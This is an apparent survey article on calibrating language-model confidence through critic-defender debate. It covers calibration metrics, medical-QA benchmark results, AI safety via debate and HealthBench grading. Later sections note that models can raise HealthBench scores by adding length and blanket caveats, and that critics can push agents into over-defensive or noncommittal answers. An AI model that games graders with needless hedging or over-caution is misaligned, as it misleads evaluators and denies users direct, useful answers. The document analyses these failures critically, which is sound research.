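# Critic and defender agents as a way to calibrated uncertainty in language-model answers

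## Confidence, calibration and hedging in language-model answers

A large language model is a program that answers questions by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and false statements usually sound as fluent and confident as true ones. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. Most language models are *overconfident* to differing degrees, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy. This matters most when readers will act on answers they cannot check, which is one reason so much of the research measuring it uses medical questions.

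One proposed way to calibrate a language model's uncertainty is to have a critic agent attack a draft answer and a defender agent reply, so that the final answer expresses the doubt that remains after their exchange. Getting a model to express more doubt is easy, but getting it to do so specifically in its wrong answers is much harder. Telling these two results apart requires suitable metrics.

### Five signals of doubt

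The most direct signal of a model's confidence is a percentage that it writes when a user asks for one. This works with any model, including closed commercial ones, but the percentage is also generated text and need not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. On a multiple-choice question, these token probabilities show how likely the model was to answer "B". Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure this way because different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

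Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem. The user asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls in group $k$, their *semantic entropy* is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. This is zero when every sample agrees and highest when the samples are spread evenly across the groups. The method requires ten answers instead of one, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

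A *hedge* is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "probably" or "the evidence is limited". Comparing hedges with outcomes requires converting the words into numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives each of ten fixed phrases a probability range, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely" and 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". Hedges in free prose have no assigned ranges, so grading them requires other methods.

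A model can also decline to answer, but a refusal doesn't show degrees of confidence, and the reason for it may have nothing to do with doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some about the exact words of well-known books. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models accounted for most of the refusals on the book questions, largely on copyright grounds. Anthropic's models almost never refused and instead gave answers with lower confidence percentages.

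A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely for the same answer. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence of small open models on hard ten-option questions was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token probability and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

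Repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and then drew three more answers to each. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples repeated the error. The models' stated confidence was also unstable. When the researchers asked for it again in equivalent words, with the answer held fixed, it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

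Hedges are the least reliable of these confidence signals. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if they use them differently from people. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average agreement among samples for each hedge, then checked whether that average held for new sentences. GPT-5's hedges were off by an average of 0.11 within one task and 0.26 across tasks. Most models' hedges stayed in roughly the same order of confidence from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The same model's "probably" may therefore indicate different levels of confidence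 in different kinds of answers.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Each answer $i$ has a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if $\Pr(y=1 \mid c=p) = p$ for every confidence $p$ it uses. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the distance from that ideal. It sorts the $n$ answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

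$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

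$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In an example with ten answers, five have 90% confidence, and four of those are right. The other five have 70% confidence, and two of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the first group and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 70%, while each wrong answer contributes 0.81 at 90% and 0.49 at 70%. The total is 2.50, or 0.25 per answer, the same score a model would get by giving every answer 50% confidence. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs.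 The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71.

Here is what happens to the three measures under some changes to the confidence figures. The answers themselves stay the same.

| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: five at 90%, five at 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
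| Every figure 20 points lower | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Each group at its own accuracy: 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| All ten at the overall accuracy, 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Only the wrong answer at 90% moves, to 70% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.83 |

Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score is a *uniform shift*. It halves ECE and improves the Brier score, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong. AUROC doesn't change because the answers stay in the same order. Putting 60% on all ten answers is perfectly calibrated but useless, as Lin and colleagues note of constant confidence in general. The last row shows the kind of change we would want from a good critic, which finds the one error among the most confident answers and lowers the confidence assigned to it. AUROC rises to 0.83, but ECE gets *worse* because the 70% group now includes another wrong answer while its confidence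 stays at 70%. Judging methods by ECE alone would therefore mean choosing the uniform shift and rejecting the critic.

The Brier score responds to both properties, and a decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy (1973) shows how. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the figures as stated that is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25. After the uniform shift it is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, so the whole improvement comes out of the penalty. (Some papers sum the squared errors over every answer option, which gives a score between 0 and 2 that one can't compare with the version here.)

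*Recalibration* repairs the penalty directly, by adjusting scores afterwards with a formula fitted to known outcomes. Platt scaling turns a raw score $s$ into a probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the answers survives, and so does AUROC. Temperature scaling, a relative with a single parameter, divides the network's raw option scores by one fitted number before it converts them to probabilities. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applied it to two small open models whose option probabilities had an ECE between 0.242 and 0.486, and it removed 82% to 93% of the error. The repaired probabilities were still rather vague. To include the right option 90% of the time, the better model had to keep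 63% of the options on English questions, on average. Still, this is about as cheap as a repair can be, and it sets a bar: an arrangement of several agents that only lowers the general level of confidence does a job that one fitted number can do, at least wherever marked questions of the same kind exist.

Even as a measure of calibration, ECE has limits. Its value depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, and small samples distort it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), on questions about medical images, also describes "confidence compression", where a method gets a low ECE by giving confidence figures close to its average accuracy, though these figures do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models with similar Brier scores can also have very different ECEs. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a comparison on oral blistering diseases, Claude Opus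 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had Brier scores of 0.104 and 0.109, but ECEs of 0.251 and 0.083.

### How well models do alone on medical questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent comparison of models' stated confidence percentages in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave six models the same 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of medical-school-level multiple-choice questions. The first prompt asked for an explanation and an option letter. The second showed the model its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely certain. The figures are averages over specialties.

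| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The models rank differently on accuracy and calibration. Gemini 2.5 is second on accuracy but fifth on ECE. The subject affects calibration more than the choice of model does. Average ECE ran from 0.041 on skin disease to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where all the models were overconfident. I would not rely on small differences, such as 0.060 against 0.063, because each specialty has only 100 questions and Boie and colleagues ran no significance tests.

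They also wrongly infer from an ECE of 0.10 that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong. ECE averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction, so an underconfident model can have the same score with hardly any confident errors. We can also learn little from a low ECE at this level of accuracy, because a model could score close to zero by writing "91%" under every answer.

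In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured both calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions, with 870 from six common specialties such as cardiology and pediatrics and 940 from five less common fields such as clinical psychology. The questions were of six types, including diagnosis, treatment and definition. Each model wrote out an answer with its chosen letter, and the researchers compared token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy over ten samples. Semantic entropy did best overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B on the common specialties, it reached an AUROC (discrimination) of 0.837 and an ECE (calibration error) of 0.051, compared with 0.661 and 0.168 for average token probability.

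Models that answered more medical questions correctly were not always better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence. In a run with more random sampling, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got 42% of questions right and Llama-3.1-70B got 78%, yet their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.873. The larger model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.040 compared with 0.101. Discrimination also varied by subject, even at equal accuracy. GPT-4.1, which Testoni and Calixto tested separately, answered about 93% of questions correctly in both clinical psychology and clinical laboratory science, but its AUROC was 0.95 in psychology and 0.71 in laboratory science. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest type. The biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on them but the worst calibration and discrimination.

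Testoni and Calixto also tested a signal that takes less compute, for two models that write out their reasoning. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, and fitted a regression from those counts to correctness on 40% of the questions. On the rest, DeepSeek-R1-70B's ECE was 0.014, better than with semantic entropy, but its AUROC of 0.793 was worse. The ECE comparison is not quite fair, because the regression was fitted to known outcomes and the other signals were not recalibrated.

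Studies disagree on whether agreement among samples is generally the best signal. On the trivia questions used by Meyer and colleagues, the percentage stated with the answer was a better signal than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 against 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. Testoni and Calixto used ten extra samples, but Meyer and colleagues used three, and their two models made 17 errors in total. Coarse agreement scores and the small number of errors may therefore partly explain the conflict.

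Newer models are still overconfident. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, which mixes ordinary licensing-exam questions with 277 altered ones that have no correct medical option. With medium reasoning effort, the model answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, but its average stated probability was 97.3%. ECE was 0.146 and AUROC was 0.801. The model gave a probability of 0.9 or more for 180 of its 237 errors. Roughly three quarters of the errors were on the altered questions, and the model answered 94.6% of the others correctly.

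The same study compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Jev was better calibrated (ECE 0.063) and discriminated better (AUROC 0.845) on MetaMedQA, but it was less accurate. Both models were right about 94% of the time on roughly the most confident half of their answers. A clinic that only wants to know which answers to send to a doctor can therefore do as well with a miscalibrated model as with a calibrated one, provided somebody sets the cut-off on local data.

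That local data has to resemble the real task. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) found that Jev's probabilities almost exactly matched its accuracy on Spanish specialty-exam questions. On diagnostic case descriptions, its average probability was 66% but its accuracy was 50%. Among answers with a probability of 90% or higher, 98.5% were right on the exam and 84.6% on the cases, although the second figure is based on 13 answers.

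GPT-6 Sol performed worst on questions it should have declined to answer. The correct choice for 162 of the MetaMedQA questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and the model picked it for 8.6% of them. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho had not told the model that some questions might be unanswerable, and they point to earlier work in which such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. That rate counts only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show how often the warning also made GPT-4o decline questions it would have answered correctly.

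## How a critic and a defender are meant to produce a calibrated answer

The critic should help a model identify which of its answers to doubt by finding faults in specific answers. A warning that some questions may be unanswerable can't do this because it applies equally to every question. The defender should rebut the critic's false alarms, and a judge then decides which objections still stand.

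### From draft to final wording

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and the draft answer is "This drug is safe throughout pregnancy at 20 mg a day." The critic objects that the trials included nobody in the first trimester and that 20 mg exceeds the licensed dose. The defender cites the licence, which allows 40 mg, and concedes the point about the trials. The judge dismisses the objection about the dose and upholds the one about the trials. The final answer keeps the dose and adds that evidence on the first trimester is limited. Unlike a general reminder to consult a specialist, this hedge applies to one claim and gives the reason for the doubt.

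Criticism of one claim can easily affect how a writer treats others. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026), a writing agent expanded 25 short business drafts in response to a reviewing agent's comments, with no defender. When a comment covered several issues, the writer kept only 40% of the claims that no comment had addressed. Splitting the comments into single issues raised this to 70%, and an instruction not to weaken other claims raised it to 88%. A critic should therefore aim each objection at a single claim.

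*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system with challengers, defenders and a separate adjudicator. Each agent's position is a list of claims, the evidence and assumptions behind them, and open uncertainties. Every claim has a strength between 0 and 1 and can be no stronger than the weakest item it depends on. When another agent challenges an item, the defender must refute the challenge, concede it or defer it. The adjudicator scores both sides and rules for the one that leads by a set margin. The defender must then weaken its position after a loss or strengthen it after a win. If neither side leads by enough, the ruling is "unresolved", and the defender must add a new uncertainty to the list.

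This turns standing objections into written hedges, but not into a calibrated probability. The uncertainties have no strength values, so adding one does not lower any number. By default, the overall strength of a position is the average strength of its $n$ claims multiplied by $n/(n+1)$. Four claims at 0.9 give 0.72, and a single claim at 0.9 gives 0.45, so the figure depends on how many claims an agent makes as well as how likely they are. Giovannelli and Kent could not check calibration because they ran the system on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. The outcome depended largely on the adjudicator's standards. The empiricist agent came out ahead when the adjudicator judged by logic, but an agent that accepted faith and revelation as evidence did better, with much the same arguments, when it judged by ethics alone.

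In *MAVEN*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate argument from research so that no agent both makes a claim and verifies it. A Skeptic turns the draft's weak points into questions. A Responder defends the draft using only the model's own knowledge, which stops it from collecting one-sided support for a wrong answer. A Researcher checks the same claims separately, and a Judge compares the draft with the Researcher's findings. In the tested version, however, the Researcher also relied on the model's memory, so it and the Responder could make the same mistake.

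The Judge in this system can accept the draft, reject it or order a new plan, but it cannot rule that a point remains open. In the published example, the question is whether goldfish are harder to care for than isopods, a group of crustaceans that includes woodlice. The first draft correctly answered yes. The Skeptic asked for the biochemistry of an aquarium's nitrogen cycle, and the Judge sent the draft back. The revised draft added detail but no hedge, and it used more certain wording, calling goldfish "unequivocally more difficult".

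A system can also record what happened to each objection. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a critic and a proposer that argued over explanations for unexpected biological findings. A judge model then sorted the proposer's replies to 332 demands by kind. The last column below, which is not from their study, gives the wording that each kind of reply would call for in a critic-and-defender system.

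| Label | What the reply does | Share | Final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim | 61% | Correct or hedge the claim |
| Answered | Gives a reason or evidence against the demand | 27% | Keep the claim |
| Partial | Meets only part of the demand | 9% | Hedge the part left open |
| Dropped | Ignores the demand | 3% | Hedge the claim |

Byun and colleagues told the judge model to ignore which side was scientifically right, so "answered" means only that the proposer gave some reason for its refusal. A judge that sets confidence has to decide whether that reason is sound. The high rate of concessions is also ambiguous, because the critic may have found many real faults or the proposer may have given in too easily.

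The defender is a poor choice to set the final confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and a model that defended its answer against criticism did not lower its confidence. The researchers had told the models to be confident, which may partly explain this, but any defender is similarly told to argue for the draft.

The agent that writes the final answer should see the rulings, not the whole argument. Chang gave the writer every concern with an estimate of how likely readers were to raise it, and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, but the writer still included one rated at 10%. Chang then added a filter that passed on only the more likely concerns. Unnecessary defensive statements across the 25 reports fell from 59 without review to 2 with the filter, and the share of the drafts' claims that survived rose from 80% to 93%. However, the filter selected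 concerns by how likely readers were to raise them, not by whether they were true, so a critic-and-defender system needs a ruling on the evidence at that stage.

### Origins in AI debate

The design derives from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way to train models on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

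Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a very large number. A judge can't check the total, but a debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for at least one half of the range. The opponent points to that half, the debater splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If both debaters played perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, since they don't expect real models to play perfectly.

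"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Two search programs, one assigned the true label and the other a false one, revealed pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. With six of these pixels, the true label won 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% accuracy for the classifier when it saw six random pixels. This supports the idea that an opponent makes lying harder, but the programs couldn't misreport pixels, and the experiment didn't involve language or stated confidence.

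Irving and colleagues also suggest that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend that admission. For example, one debater might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare as holiday destinations, and the opponent would have to find an advantage that decides between them. When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything, and that people could only partly detect this failure.

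In that proposal, debate is used to train a model, which can later answer without an opponent. In *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) instead had agents argue while answering a question, and used the argument to set confidence. No agent had the role of critic, defender or judge. Six agents first answered independently. A second group was then assigned those answers as positions, argued for them in up to three sentences, and rated one another's arguments. Each agent saw one argument for its position and one against, along with the ratings and the number of agents on each side. It gave a final answer and its reasons for changing or keeping its confidence, then stated a new confidence figure. The system took the majority answer and averaged the confidence figures.

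This method had the lowest ECE on four of six tasks. Compared with a baseline that combined six samples with stated confidence, it had a lower ECE on five tasks but a worse Brier score on four. On a set of science questions, for example, ECE fell from 0.053 to 0.035 while the Brier score rose from 0.094 to 0.129. The confidence figures were closer to accuracy on average but worse at predicting whether individual answers were right. The results also don't isolate the effect of argument, because the agents could write programs, check facts by search and see how many others agreed with them.

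One weakness of debate is that a critic can know an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known efficient method will find a factor, so the opponent can't say which claim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the opponent express doubt as probabilities.

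The game has a *prover*, which breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an *estimator*, which gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover picks the claim whose estimate it judges most inaccurate and marks that estimate as too high or too low. It then breaks the claim down further, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover gains if the new probabilities move the estimate in the direction it predicted and loses if they move it the other way. Human judgment settles the last and smallest claim.

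If one of ten claims is false and neither player can identify it, the estimator can still express justified doubt by giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has little to gain, because whichever claim it chooses is probably true and the estimate is off by only 0.1. But if the estimator is needlessly doubtful and gives 50% to a claim the prover can identify as true, the prover can choose that claim and gain from the 0.5 error.

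Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. A long argument that fails if any one step fails is much less stable, and the estimator can defeat it by raising modest doubts about several steps, even if every step is correct. The game therefore rejects some true answers in order to avoid accepting some false ones. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a new definition of stability fixed. The proofs assume that the players find good strategies. In *When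 Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained small models to play the game, and the estimator's Brier score did not reliably improve.

### Why a critic might need a defender

In the holiday example, a judge may prefer Bali because it is warm, forgetting that the traveller has no passport. The critic points out that a passport won't arrive in time, and the defender replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The critic could therefore alert the judge to a serious problem, and the defender could keep the judge from rejecting a good answer because of it.

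Supporters of these designs also hope to keep a model from committing to an answer too early. Yao and colleagues argue that an early mistake in a single chain of reasoning can carry through to the end unchecked. Part of their system's remedy comes before the Skeptic begins, when several agents propose answers and drafts from different perspectives, so any benefit would not be due to the Skeptic and Responder alone.

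The defender's most distinctive purpose is to stop the critic from lowering confidence in everything. A critic told to find faults will usually raise some objection, even to a correct answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their Skeptic can cause over-correction or noncommittal answers on simple questions, even with the Responder in place. A defender doesn't guarantee restraint, because the judge must be able to tell a good reply from a merely persuasive one.

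### When a standing objection is evidence of an error

A critic and defender can improve a confidence estimate only if objections survive more often against wrong drafts than against right ones. Let $p$ be the probability before the exchange that a draft is right. Let $a$ be the probability that at least one objection still stands at the end if the draft is wrong, and $b$ the same probability if it is right.

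The probability that a draft is right and has a standing objection is $pb$. The probability that it is wrong and has one is $(1-p)a$. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, divides the first figure by the sum of the two:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{objection stands}) = \frac{pb}{pb+(1-p)a}$$

The same reasoning applies to drafts that the judge has cleared of all objections:

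$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

Of 1,000 drafts with $p = 0.7$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Objections stand against 140 of the right drafts and 180 of the wrong ones. So 44% of the drafts with a standing objection are right (140 of 320), compared with 82% of the cleared drafts (560 of 680).

The average over all 1,000 drafts is still 70%. If the model's confidence was already correct on average, a sound exchange has to raise confidence in cleared answers as well as lower it in the others. If the model was overconfident, the average should fall, but recalibration alone could lower it. The exchange is worthwhile because it separates the 44% group from the 82% group.

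The next table shows how different defenders would change this example. The AUROC and Brier figures hold if every draft starts at 70% and the judge then assigns the correct probability to each group. With two confidence levels and $a$ at least as large as $b$, AUROC is $(1+a-b)/2$.

| Effect of the defender | $a$ | $b$ | Right if an objection stands | Right if cleared | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
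| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.2 | 44% | 82% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Removes only false objections | 0.6 | 0.05 | 16% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Talks away half of all objections | 0.3 | 0.1 | 44% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Talks away only objections to wrong drafts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 |

A defender who removes only false objections reduces the number of right answers with a hedge from 140 to 35. It can't help with the 120 wrong drafts that the critic missed, so the critic's ability to find errors limits the whole system. If the defender instead removes half of all objections, true and false alike, 44% of the hedged answers are still right, because $a$ and $b$ fall in proportion, but the number of errors among the cleared answers rises from 120 to 210. In the last row $a = b$, so the judge learns nothing from whether an objection stands, and every answer keeps its original 70% probability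 of being right.

A judge that trusts the critic too much can make confidence estimates worse. Suppose objections stand against 60% of correct drafts and 60% of incorrect ones, as might happen with a critic that keeps asking for more detail. If the judge still assigns 44% to drafts with a standing objection and 82% to the rest, ECE is 0.21 and the Brier score is 0.26. Assigning every draft 70%, the share that are correct, would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21.

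The right amount of doubt also depends on how likely the draft was to be right before the objection. On easy questions where 95% of drafts are right, a draft with a standing objection is still 86% likely to be right, with the same values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. A judge who hedged equally strongly whenever an objection stood would make these answers far too doubtful.

Counting objections can also mislead the judge. Suppose a draft is 70% likely to be right before two objections are raised, each with these rates. If the objections are independent and both stand, the likelihood falls to 21%. If they describe the same fault in different words, it falls only to 44%, the same as for one objection. Two runs of a critic may also raise different points. In Chang's tests, two reviews of the same text overlapped by only about 60%. Byun and colleagues reran their system from the same opening hypotheses.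 Matched hypotheses always described the same mechanism when there was no criticism, but after one round of criticism, between 58% and 76% of the matched pairs described different mechanisms.

The critic and the author of the draft may share a false belief, especially if they are copies of one model. This lowers $a$ for the same errors that repeated sampling misses. Lin and colleagues list false consensus among agents that fail together as a source of uncertainty. They suggest responding with arbitration or by keeping dissenting views, but neither helps if no agent dissents.

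Researchers can estimate $a$ and $b$ by running the full exchange on questions with known answers and counting how often objections stand against right and wrong drafts. Running the critic without the defender on the same drafts would show whether the defender's replies remove mostly false objections or true ones. The estimates apply only to similar questions and to the same critic, defender and judge, since changing any of these can alter both rates.

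## Grading the hedges in medical answers, from HealthBench on

To count how often objections stand against right and wrong drafts, we need to know which drafts are right. Exam questions come with an answer key, but a patient's question usually calls for several sentences of advice, some of them hedged. Someone has to judge whether the advice is correct and whether the hedges are warranted. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a large attempt to do this with criteria written by physicians.

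### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations with patients or clinicians, each ending with a message that the model must answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something an answer might do and carries between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for useful content and negative points for errors and harmful advice.

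A grader model, GPT-4.1 in the official version, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points $w_j$ for all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j\,\text{met}} w_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from their own company's medical assistant, DR. INFO. A user asked about a haemophilia patient with falling blood pressure who kept bleeding into a joint. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It didn't tell the user to call for emergency help, so it missed 10 points on one criterion and lost 10 on a separate, negative one. It missed another 8 by giving no specific dose of clotting factor. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

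Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero before averaging. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) averages first, so negative scores lower the average. The difference can matter on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for DR. INFO on that subset and quote a published score of 0.46 for GPT-5. If the published score came from averaging first, the comparison favours their product.

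In both procedures, points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. An answer can therefore leave out an important hedge and still score well by being thorough elsewhere.

### Reducible and irreducible doubt

HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, one of which is responding under uncertainty, or "hedging". Physicians also labelled prompts by the kind of doubt involved. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used these labels to see where physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. The third column below is an interpretation of what each label calls for and isn't part of their study.

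| Label | Source of the doubt | What a good answer would do | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible | Missing details or an ambiguous question | Ask for the details, or say how they would change the advice | 28.0% |
| Irreducible only | Medicine has no clear answer | Explain what is unknown | 13.4% |
| None | No real doubt | Answer directly | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed more about answers when information was missing, but not when the question was medically ambiguous. This matters for a critic because "the draft doesn't consider the patient's kidney function" is an objection about missing information, and even physicians often disagree about whether an answer handles such a gap well. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause.

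An example from Ravichandran and colleagues shows how answers in the hedging theme are graded. A user demanded a final cause for a headache and refused to give any more information. DR. INFO replied that it couldn't make a diagnosis from so little, listed possible causes from dehydration to infection, and recommended seeing a professional. The company gave its own assistant the full 10 points under two criteria, 5 for hedging appropriately in uncertain areas and 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice.

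A stricter grader might have withheld the second 5 points, because the user asked for one cause and didn't get it. The first criterion is also easy to meet, since a model that gave the same cautious reply about every symptom would earn those points here and on any other question where doubt is appropriate. This habit can be detected only on questions that have a clear answer and criteria that penalise needless hedging.

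### Scores on the hedging theme

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report scores by theme on HealthBench Hard, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using medical dialogues and new criteria that another model wrote with HealthBench's criteria as examples. They kept the HealthBench Hard conversations out of that process.

| Model | Total | Hedging theme | Accuracy criteria |
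|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0 | 12.2 | 24.1 |
| The same model after training | 37.3 | 43.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 16.1 | 20.4 | 33.7 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 34.5 | 40.9 | 41.3 |

The trained model's hedging score more than tripled, but better hedging may not account for all of the gain. Hedging is a theme, meaning a group of conversations, and a theme's score includes every criterion attached to those conversations, whether or not it concerns doubt. The model's completeness score rose from 0.8 to 48.9 over the same training, which would raise its score on any theme. Its communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 42.1.

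Longer answers have an advantage because each extra piece of advice or caveat is another chance to meet a criterion. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found that its starting model lost points mostly by leaving out required content and much less often by meeting negative criteria. Adding caveats is therefore a fairly safe way for a model to raise its score.

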